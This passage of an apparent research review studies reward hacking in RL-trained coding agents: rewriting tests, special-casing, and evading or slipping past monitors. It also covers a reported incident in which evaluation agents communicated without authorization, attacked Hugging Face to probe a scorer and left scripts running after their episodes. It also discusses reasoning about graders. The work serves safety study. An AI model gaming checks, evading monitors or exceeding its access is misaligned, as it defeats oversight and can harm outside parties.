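Raising the share of cheating examples made hacking start sooner. Khalifa and colleagues also tested sets of 2,000 examples in which 5, 10 or 20 per cent were hacks. Llama-3.2-3B reached a hacking rate of about 80 per cent with all three sets, but got there faster with more cheating examples. For Qwen2.5-3B, the share also affected the final rate, which was about 19 per cent when 5 per cent of the examples were hacks and 45 to 52 per cent with the larger shares.

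The examples also determined how Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct cheated, and it almost always rewrote the test file as they did. Reinforcement learning amplified cheating that the earlier training had introduced. When the researchers removed the cheating examples and repeated the same reinforcement learning, hacking stayed near zero and the model solved about 78 per cent of the problems honestly.

This kind of contamination also occurs outside experiments. Rajan checked 873 successful attempts from the data used to train an open coding agent, SWE-agent-LM-32B. In 19.4 per cent, the submitted patch behaved differently from the original fix on a case described in the bug report, and a language model judged 6.9 per cent of all the attempts to be wrong fixes. Some were plainly special-cased, including one that checked for the exact item in the test. Others may have been honest mistakes, so the share that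 would teach a model to cheat is probably lower.

### Hacking without deliberate help

Two of the eight models that Khalifa and colleagues tested, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, learned to hack without any examples of cheating. The other six became better at the real task. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct reached a hacking rate of about 60 per cent, always by changing the target number. In one case it had to make 57 but could get only 175, so it changed the target to 175.

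The model discovered this without a hint, but the environment made it easy to find. The prompt included both files, instructed the model to return edited versions of both, and stated that it would earn a reward only if the test passed. The model therefore had to write out the target number in every attempt, and it could cheat by changing that number.

The Qwen-Turbo runs in *The Verification Horizon* used real software and much longer attempts. The paper trained the model with and without a monitor that searched each attempt for suspicious behaviour and penalized it, then tested both versions of the model on three versions of SWE-bench.

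| Average over three benchmarks | Without monitor | With monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts that triggered the monitor | 37.8% | 1.3% |
| Passed, but triggered the monitor | 28.6% | 0.6% |
| Passed without triggering it | 40.2% | 60.5% |

The share of clean passes fell sharply late in the unmonitored run, even though the overall pass rate could stay high. The overall pass rate, which counts both clean and illegitimate passes, was 68.8 per cent without the monitor and 61.1 per cent with it. Training on the tests alone therefore produced a model that passed more tests but solved fewer tasks legitimately.

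The monitor mostly looked for attempts to find the original fix, such as opening the page where the developers had published it, so these runs are stronger evidence that training can teach an agent to look up answers than that it can teach an agent to edit tests. The same monitor also helped train one of the two models and then judged both. That model could have learned some shortcuts that the monitor missed, which would make the improvement look larger than it was. The team tried to limit this by reviewing new attempts throughout training and adding recurring shortcuts to the list.

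Khalifa and colleagues describe two earlier reports, both from 2025, of similar behaviour at the large laboratories. In one, by researchers at OpenAI, a model trained on coding tasks learned to rewrite scoring scripts, then to hide its intentions when training put more pressure on its reasoning. In the other, from Anthropic, Claude models that learned to cheat on coding tasks also misbehaved in unrelated settings, including by sabotaging safety-related code. These models are now old, but the reports show that developers used training environments with flaws that allowed such cheating.

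### Whether character training prevents hacking

A developer might try to prevent hacking by first training the model to value honest work. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) tested this in *It's Just a Small Weapon* with gpt-oss-20b, an open reasoning model from OpenAI. They wrote short constitutions whose rules included never gaming an evaluation. They trained the model on documents about a constitution, then on answers that followed it, and finally with 60 reinforcement learning updates in which another model scored how well the answers followed it.

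The researchers then trained the model in coding environments that rewarded hacking. They measured the effect with ImpossibleBench, a set of tasks whose tests contradict the instructions, so a model can pass only by cheating or special-casing. Without character training, the hacking rate on one part of the benchmark rose from 3 to 38 per cent. The character-trained models also learned to hack, and continuing to reward them for following the constitution during this training did not reduce the hacking.

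After the same hacking training, the character-trained models still cheated less than the original model on short writing tasks whose prompts state an exploitable scoring rule. But on the coding tasks, monitors caught a smaller share of the character-trained models' hacks than of the original model's.

In a companion experiment, Khursheed and colleagues rewarded the model for answering harmful requests that had been rewritten as mathematics problems. After 60 updates, the character-trained models gave harmful answers to 60 per cent of such requests and the original model to 82 per cent. After 120 updates, the two rates were about the same. The paper's title comes from this experiment, in which a model wrote in its reasoning that a homemade blade was "just a small weapon".

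The coding result is unsurprising given the starting rate. If a model cheats in 3 per cent of its attempts, a thousand attempts contain about 30 examples. Even if character training had cut that rate to 0.3 per cent, a thousand attempts would still contain about three, each of which could earn a reward. Character training would have to make cheating far rarer than that to stop later training from finding it. Before the hacking training began, the character-trained models already hacked about as often as the original model on the SWE-bench part of ImpossibleBench.

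### Did training teach the errors or find them?

*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026; not the Zhang who surveyed orchestration) reports a different result. It examines what happens when a test suite accidentally accepts wrong programs. Zhang registered the main comparisons before collecting the data, which makes it harder to choose a favourable analysis afterwards.

Zhang trained three small models, with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, on 250 short Python problems. Each problem had about three original tests and about a hundred extra ones from another project. Zhang rewarded one version of each model for passing the original tests and the other for passing the extra ones. The main runs lasted 400 GRPO updates, with five repeats of each version and no KL penalty.

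The leaky tests inflated the reward but did little measurable harm. In the main model, the version trained on the original tests earned 8.4 points more reward during training than the other version. On new problems, scored with the extra tests, it was only 0.2 points behind, and the true gap was probably no more than about 0.75 points. Programs that passed the original tests but failed the extra ones made up about 15 per cent of those that earned reward. That share did not grow in the main model or in one of the other two, and it fell in the third. On close inspection, about half of these programs in the main model were actually incorrect, while the rest had failed for reasons such as faulty extra tests.

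Zhang then looked for the same errors in the untrained models by sampling new programs from them and keeping those that passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. Nine of 11 recurring errors made up at least as large a share of the untrained models' mistakes as of the trained models' mistakes. A simple check of the untrained model also predicted well which problems would later reward wrong programs. The leaky tests were rewarding mistakes that the models already made, and Zhang found no sign that training had taught them to exploit the tests.

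New runs of 800 updates with two of the models also showed no growth. The test could have detected a fairly small increase in one model, but in the other it would probably have missed a rise of four percentage points over the whole run.

*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) reached the opposite conclusion with logic puzzles. Each puzzle describes several trains, including whether each goes east or west. The model has to find a rule, such as "trains with a red car go east". A weak verifier checks only whether the answer puts each train in the right group, so a model can pass by listing the eastbound trains. A stronger verifier renames all the trains, so a list fails but a real rule still works.

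The researchers trained two copies of the same model, one with each verifier. With the weak verifier, a gap between the two scores appeared midway through training and kept widening, while the gap stayed near zero with the strong verifier. Because only the verifier differed, the weak verifier must have encouraged the listing strategy. The experiment does not show whether the model had occasionally written such lists before training.

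The two results are compatible if the kind of error matters. Listing the trains works on every puzzle, so success on one puzzle can make the strategy more likely on the others. The wrong programs in Zhang's study were specific to their problems. Even on the problem with the most recurring errors, all 55 confirmed wrong programs were different, so training had no single trick to reinforce. Li, Pandey and Chen saw a similar contrast in their multiplication experiment, where a wrong answer was more likely to spread if many prompts accepted it.

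The reward gap may also have differed. A wrong Python program earns the same reward as a correct one, and the models could solve many of the problems honestly. Listing trains increases reward most when the real rule is hard to find. Among released models, Helff and colleagues found 40 such shortcuts at the ten easiest levels of their benchmark and 458 at the ten hardest. GPT-5-mini took no shortcuts at its lowest reasoning setting and 84 at its highest. Model size and the length of training could also explain part of the difference.

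Neither study shows reinforcement learning producing a trick that the starting model could not have produced. The measured starting rates in the other experiments were also fairly high, at 0.9 per cent for Qwen3-8B and 3 per cent for gpt-oss-20b. Training can make behaviour that starts at those rates dominant without having to find anything very rare.

### The effect of KL penalties

The table lists the set-ups for which both the length of training and the treatment of the KL penalty are clear.

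| Set-up | Updates | Change in hacking | KL coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues, tricks described in the prompt | 500 | Rose to nearly all passing programs | 0 |
| Hu and colleagues, tricks described in documents | 500 | Rose in all four models | 0.01 |
| Khalifa and colleagues, cheating examples | About 500–600 | From near zero to over 96% in two models | None listed |
| Khalifa and colleagues, no examples | About 500–600 | Two of eight models learned to hack | None listed |
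| Zhang, leaky tests | 400 or 800 | No growth in the share of wrong programs | 0 |

The only KL penalty in the table was too weak to have much effect. Hu and colleagues gave 4 points of reward for passing the tests and used a KL coefficient of 0.01, so a hack with a base probability of one in ten million would lose only 0.16 points to the penalty. The best policy under that objective would hack almost every time. The experiment without a penalty used different prompts, starting models and numbers of attempts per problem, so comparing the two does not isolate the penalty's effect. Zhang's runs show that removing the penalty is not enough to make wrong programs spread.

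A much stronger penalty could have limited the hacking, but it would also have limited honest learning. Suppose a model hacks once in a hundred attempts before training, a successful hack earns 1 and everything else earns 0. Keeping hacking below 10 per cent at the optimum would require a β of at least 0.42, more than eight times the value in the earlier worked example. The same penalty would also stop a correct solution that starts at 1 per cent from rising above about 10 per cent.

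*Right in the Right Way* (2026) reports this trade-off in practice. Strengthening the KL penalty kept a model's answers closer to human ones but limited the gain in reward, and removing it had the opposite effect. The paper also reports that, on Countdown-Code, a model trained only on the test result quickly learned to exploit it. Adding a reward learned from demonstrations nearly eliminated the hacking and greatly improved accuracy, even though 10 per cent of the demonstrations contained hacks.

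KL divergence from the reference model is also a poor warning sign of cheating. In *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025) trained one model on mathematics problems that included the answer, disguised as a problem number, and another on the same task without the disguised answer. The first model learned to copy the answer. KL divergence rose similarly in both runs, so a developer watching it could not have told which model was cheating. The evidence comes from mathematics, but a coding agent that learns to fix bugs without cheating also moves away from its reference model.

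Measures aimed directly at hacking worked better. Khalifa and colleagues reduced the reward for a detected hack by 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75. This kept hacking below 20 per cent while honest performance continued to improve, and larger deductions were more effective. If a hack earns 0.25 and an honest solution earns 1, training favours the honest solution wherever the model can find one. Instructions not to cheat also lowered hacking in this environment, but the stricter version reduced the honest success rate to zero.

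Such deductions require a way to detect hacks. In Countdown-Code, comparing the files before and after an attempt is enough to reveal every hack. Qwen-Turbo had many more ways to get around the tests, and its monitor could penalize only the patterns the team had already identified.

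## What test editing does and does not show about delegation

Coding agents have learned to earn reward by changing tests instead of fixing bugs. Delegation is also an indirect route to reward, but test editing suggests that training would find it only if training found the test edits in the first place and delegation resembles test editing in the ways that matter for learning.

### Did training find the hacks?

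In most of the experiments on coding agents, the model already hacked occasionally, or a prompt or document had described the trick to it. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) help to separate knowing about a trick from trying it. They trained four open models on programming problems whose tests had three deliberate weaknesses. When the prompt described the weaknesses and told the models not to exploit them, all four learned to hack under most of the KL coefficients tried (0, 0.005 and 0.02). Even the largest penalty was small compared with the reward for passing the tests.

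The researchers then left the tricks out of the prompt and taught the models about them through roughly 70,000 synthetic documents. With no KL penalty, both Olmo models learned to hack in both runs, while neither GPT-OSS model did in either run. This may be because the GPT-OSS models had already been through OpenAI's post-training and the Olmo models had not. Checks before reinforcement learning showed that the documents had taught the models about the tricks but mostly had not made them more likely to use them. Likewise, a policy may know what delegation is and still almost never try it.

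How often a model hacks at the start does not fully determine how soon hacks make up half of its attempts. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) recorded when this happened in 325 training runs on programming problems with known loopholes. Some models that hacked more at the start took longer to reach that point. Sampling more attempts per problem made it happen sooner, and training on easy problems before hard ones made hacking worse. The runs averaged about 59,000 attempts. If learning a behaviour takes about 35 successes, as it did in the puzzle world of Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues, a run of that size could learn one that initially appears in about one in 1,700 attempts, but probably not a much rarer one.

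### Does one indirect route lead to another?

Training reinforces the choices made in a successful rollout, such as opening a test file and changing an expected value, rather than indirectness itself. Writing instructions for a subagent involves few of the same choices, so learning to edit tests does not necessarily make a policy more likely to delegate.

A model that learns one way to cheat does not always become more likely to cheat in other ways. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes models fine-tuned on some exploits and tested on others. Qwen models hacked more on the new exploits only when explicitly asked to hack, while GPT-OSS models did so whether or not they were asked. If generalization between exploits depends on the model family, we can't assume that a model that learns to edit tests will also learn to delegate. Whether training would find delegation therefore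 depends on how well delegation itself meets the five conditions for discovery.

| Condition | Test editing | (a) Supplied subagent | (b) Search program or trained model | (c) Process that outlasts the episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It earns more than direct work | Often: it can pass tests on problems that the policy cannot solve | Sometimes: it helps most on long tasks that divide easily | Sometimes: search pays when checking is fast, but a trained model rarely beats the policy's own work | Rarely: most of its results come too late to count |
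| Training samples it | Often: some models start with cheating in 1 to 3 per cent of attempts | Usually: the prompt describes the tool, though one model never used it | Mixed: search scripts are common in code, but few tasks suggest training a model | Rarely: it takes many unusual steps |
| Reward arrives inside the episode | Yes: the tests run when the attempt ends | Yes, if the subagent reports back in time | Usually for a search program, less often for a model that takes hours to train | Mostly no: only early results count |
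| Credit reaches the decision | Usually: similar edits keep passing where honest attempts fail | Mixed: noise can hide a small gain | Mixed: the signal is clear only where direct work usually fails | No, unless developers select between whole versions of the policy |
| The gain survives the penalty | Yes at common settings: few choices have to change | Usually: one sentence can start a subagent | Usually for a search program, less surely for a trained model, because each unusual decision adds to the penalty | Doubtful: it combines many unusual decisions with little reward |

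Test editing does well on every condition. An agent that already has the test file open may need to change only one number. Human programmers routinely update expected values, skip failing tests and hard-code results, so the reference model's training data includes each of these steps in ordinary code. The tests then run within minutes, and the agent receives the reward for its edit.

A short search script has much the same advantages as test editing, so the evidence from test editing makes it fairly likely that training would find search scripts on tasks where they help.

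We can infer much less from the evidence about training a successor, which resembles the long combination lock. The successor may also be ready too late. If it needs ten hours of training, it produces no reward in an eight-hour episode, and the coding experiments never required an agent to wait that long for its reward.

### Why delegation may be easier to learn than cheating

Developers try to stop cheating but often welcome delegation. When Khalifa and colleagues reduced the reward for detected hacks, the model also cheated less on other programming benchmarks. Its hacking rate on HumanEval, for example, fell from 38 per cent to 15 per cent as the deduction grew. Models receive no such deduction for using a search script or a subagent, and Moonshot gave its orchestrator extra reward for starting subagents.

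This can reverse the order in which training favours the two behaviours. Suppose direct work on a timetable succeeds 30 per cent of the time, while editing the test and running a search script each succeed 60 per cent. If a monitor catches three quarters of the successful edits and gives them no reward, the average reward for editing is 0.15. Training then favours the script over direct work, and direct work over editing.

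Delegation is also common in the text that models learn from, such as descriptions of people dividing up jobs in ordinary workplaces. Instruction training often discourages cheating, but it does little to discourage using a search script.

Delegation may also help on a wider range of tasks. A subagent could help with both a coding task and a market report, whereas knowing how to disable a Python test is no use for the report. Li and colleagues' multiplication experiment is an extreme example of how much this breadth can matter. Under plain gradient descent, wrong answers made up 5 per cent of the rewarded answers when each prompt accepted a different wrong string, and 100 per cent when all prompts accepted the same one. Unlike the shared wrong answer, delegation doesn't earn full reward every time, so the effect would probably be weaker.

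### Discovery by reasoning

A policy that reasons before it acts can work out that delegation would help, rather than finding it by chance one token at a time. In the timetable task, it can reason that checking a timetable takes a fraction of a second, so a script could try thousands. Suppose this idea comes up in one attempt in 20, the policy acts on it half the time, and half of those attempts produce a working script. The policy then delegates successfully once in 80 attempts, without any earlier reward for delegation. Finding the same strategy by blind trial of many separate steps could take millions or billions of attempts.

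Telling a model what will be rewarded can have a large effect on what it tries. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) gave agents programming problems in which one visible test was wrong, so every correct program failed it. The instructions told agents not to tailor their code to the tests, and to report any task they could not complete as specified. When agents working alone were also told that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 cheated. In a team set-up without that sentence or any earlier submissions to copy, 4 of 68 cheated.

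None of these agents was in training. If they had been, with the same cheating rates and eight attempts per group, about 38 per cent of groups would contain at least one cheat at the lower rate and 99 per cent at the higher one. A sentence explaining how the scorer works could therefore give reinforcement learning far more examples of cheating to reinforce. Telling the policy that only the finished timetable counts, however it is produced, might similarly provide more examples of delegation.

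Reinforcement learning can also make a model reason more about its reward before any particular exploit has been rewarded. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026), researchers at OpenAI and their colleagues examine part of o3's training before any safety training. The model increasingly reasoned about how its work would be graded or monitored, and more often searched its surroundings for a grader. Successful reward hacking stayed very rare throughout. In at least one test environment, the reasoning did not get longer overall, so the model was not just writing more about everything.

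Such reasoning may have grown because it helps with ordinary tasks, for instance when a programmer's request leaves out a case that the tests check. The model would then already be reasoning about how to earn reward when it was given a task that favours delegation.

However, a model's written reasoning is an imperfect guide to why it acts. Golechha and colleagues found that some models tried to solve the problem properly in their reasoning but then submitted a hack, and that this happened more often with a high KL penalty. A developer who counts how often a policy's reasoning mentions delegation could therefore misjudge how often the policy will delegate.

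### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI ran a cybersecurity evaluation with tens of thousands of agents that it meant to keep apart. About 1,200 of them started exchanging messages through shared infrastructure, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts. The investigators relied heavily on AI agents to analyse this material, and they warn that the agents doing the analysis were often unreliable.

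Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended. They soon found another way to produce the required answers, but believed the scorer would check how they had obtained them. So they looked for a general way to fool the scorer, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI had set up no such check, and submitting the answers would have earned full marks. The agents' reasoning led them to a long, elaborate strategy when a much simpler one was available.

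The agents also delegated on a large scale. The agent that started the main message board passed its notes to another agent with the same task and a larger budget. The second agent reasoned, "We should build [a way to delegate], not own everything," and sent out hundreds of assignments. Some agents passed parts of their assignments on to others. Of 30 agents sampled at random, nine had received work directly or indirectly from the second agent. METR thinks the group reached milestones that a single agent probably could not have, although the group found no general way to fool the scorer in the period METR studied.

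This was most like grade (a) delegation, because the coordinator gave instructions to model instances that already existed. But the designers had not supplied the message board or suggested using it. Some agents also left scripts running to send information to the others after their own attempts had ended. The scripts resembled grade (c) in outlasting the episode, but they only reported what they detected and did not search for anything. They could not help the agents that wrote them, so an update based on each agent's own reward would not have reinforced leaving them running.

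The incident is better evidence that capable agents can find unsanctioned routes than it is of how often they would do so. If there were at least 20,000 agents, no more than 6 per cent used the main message board. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* points out that agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. The agents that used it may therefore have been more willing than most to join in.

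They were also working on tasks they had almost no chance of solving directly. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the board. Agents were more likely to take part when OpenAI allowed them more reasoning. Both patterns fit discovery by reasoning, since an agent that is stuck and has time left will consider more alternatives.

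### When one agent's success becomes another's example

Shared work can make a rare strategy common without any change to a model's weights. In Vaid's experiments, 94 per cent of agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat also cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work. The agents that cheated wrote their own code rather than copying the teammate's. Rejecting the cheats gave only partial protection. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them still cheated.

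The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes a similar spread among agents writing mathematical proofs. While working around a fault in the checker, one agent noticed a larger gap in the grader. The platform automatically saved accepted proofs in a shared library, where other agents looking for good techniques found the fraudulent ones.

Successful delegation might spread the same way if agents could read each other's work, and a developer would have less reason to remove it from the library. But models differ in how they respond to examples. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases when Vaid showed it an accepted cheat.

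The effect on later tasks was much weaker. Within one conversation, 70 per cent of agents that had seen a cheat accepted cheated again on a new problem, compared with 32 per cent of those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the earlier agent's notes, the rates were 39 and 32 per cent. In networks of 256 agents, cheating spread between neighbours on the first problem, but all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second. So the habit seems to have been mostly limited to the conversation or problem in which it arose.

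### Finding a route, repeating it and preferring it

Vaid used models with fixed weights, and METR studied an evaluation rather than training. One could object that both show only how capable models respond to their circumstances, not what KL-regularized training selects. How far this objection holds depends on whether we are asking if a model finds a strategy, repeats it when it earns reward, or prefers it across tasks.

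Behaviour in context is directly relevant to finding a route to delegation, because training can reinforce only what the policy does in the situations it meets. Context also affects the KL penalty, which compares the policy with the reference model in the same situation. Suppose the reference model cheats 7 per cent of the time when it works alone and 94 per cent of the time after seeing an accepted cheat. At β = 0.05, the penalty for always cheating would be 0.13 in the first situation and 0.003 in the second. A prompt or a shared file that leads the reference model to delegate would make the penalty for delegating almost as small.

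Context can also make a route rarer. In OpenAI's preliminary tests, adding the instructions and surrounding software from its products could make models more than 100 times less likely to break into infrastructure during the cybersecurity tasks. If instructions made delegation 100 times rarer, training would need 100 times as many rollouts to find it, but the KL penalty for always delegating would rise by only 0.23 at β = 0.05.

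Only training can show whether a policy repeats a route when rewarded, and the most relevant evidence is OpenAI's review of its own training runs. OpenAI trains its frontier models to start a small number of subagents with a supplied tool. In rare cases during training, agents left notes in shared infrastructure when that tool was switched off. Other agents found the notes and worked out that they could collaborate, and training reinforced this. OpenAI believes the behaviour grew out of training with the supplied tool.

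In one of the runs behind the model mainly responsible for the attack, the overall rate of unauthorized communication stayed fairly level, but serious cases, such as agents sharing data they weren't meant to share, rose sharply. Agents also probed systems outside their tasks more often as training went on, and had sometimes been rewarded for it. OpenAI's explanation suggests that rewarding grade (a) delegation can lead to unintended forms of it. But the company did not compare these runs with otherwise identical runs without the tool, or with runs under different KL penalties, so the effects of the tool and the penalty are both uncertain.

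A policy that repeats a route on familiar tasks may not prefer it on new ones. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) distinguish a narrow habit, such as always skipping difficult tests, from a general tendency to do whatever the model believes its grader rewards. They trained two copies of a model on documents making opposite claims. In one set, the grader rewarded a particular coding style and another authority, such as the user, wanted the alternative. The other set reversed these preferences. If each copy then wrote code in the style its supposed grader rewarded, the model gave more weight to the grader than to the other authority.

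During part of its reinforcement learning, o3 increasingly sided with the grader, while its preferences between the other authorities changed much less. Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that another group had trained to hack. The one based on gpt-oss-120b followed the grader far more than its unmodified version did, and the difference between the two copies rose from 33 to 86 percentage points on one coding choice. The one based on Kimi K2.5 changed much less. Learning to hack can therefore produce a broad interest in reward, but the degree varies.

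Whether a policy has learned a narrow habit or a general tendency to pursue reward matters most for forms of delegation that training rarely samples. A policy with a narrow habit might start subagents whenever a task lists many websites but never consider training a model. A policy that generally pursues reward could train one the first time it worked out that doing so would increase its reward, even if that behaviour had never been rewarded before. Reinforcement learning would then only need to strengthen the general tendency, and ordinary tasks might provide plenty of examples of it. So far, Højmark and colleagues have tested this tendency on coding style and honesty, but not on decisions to delegate.
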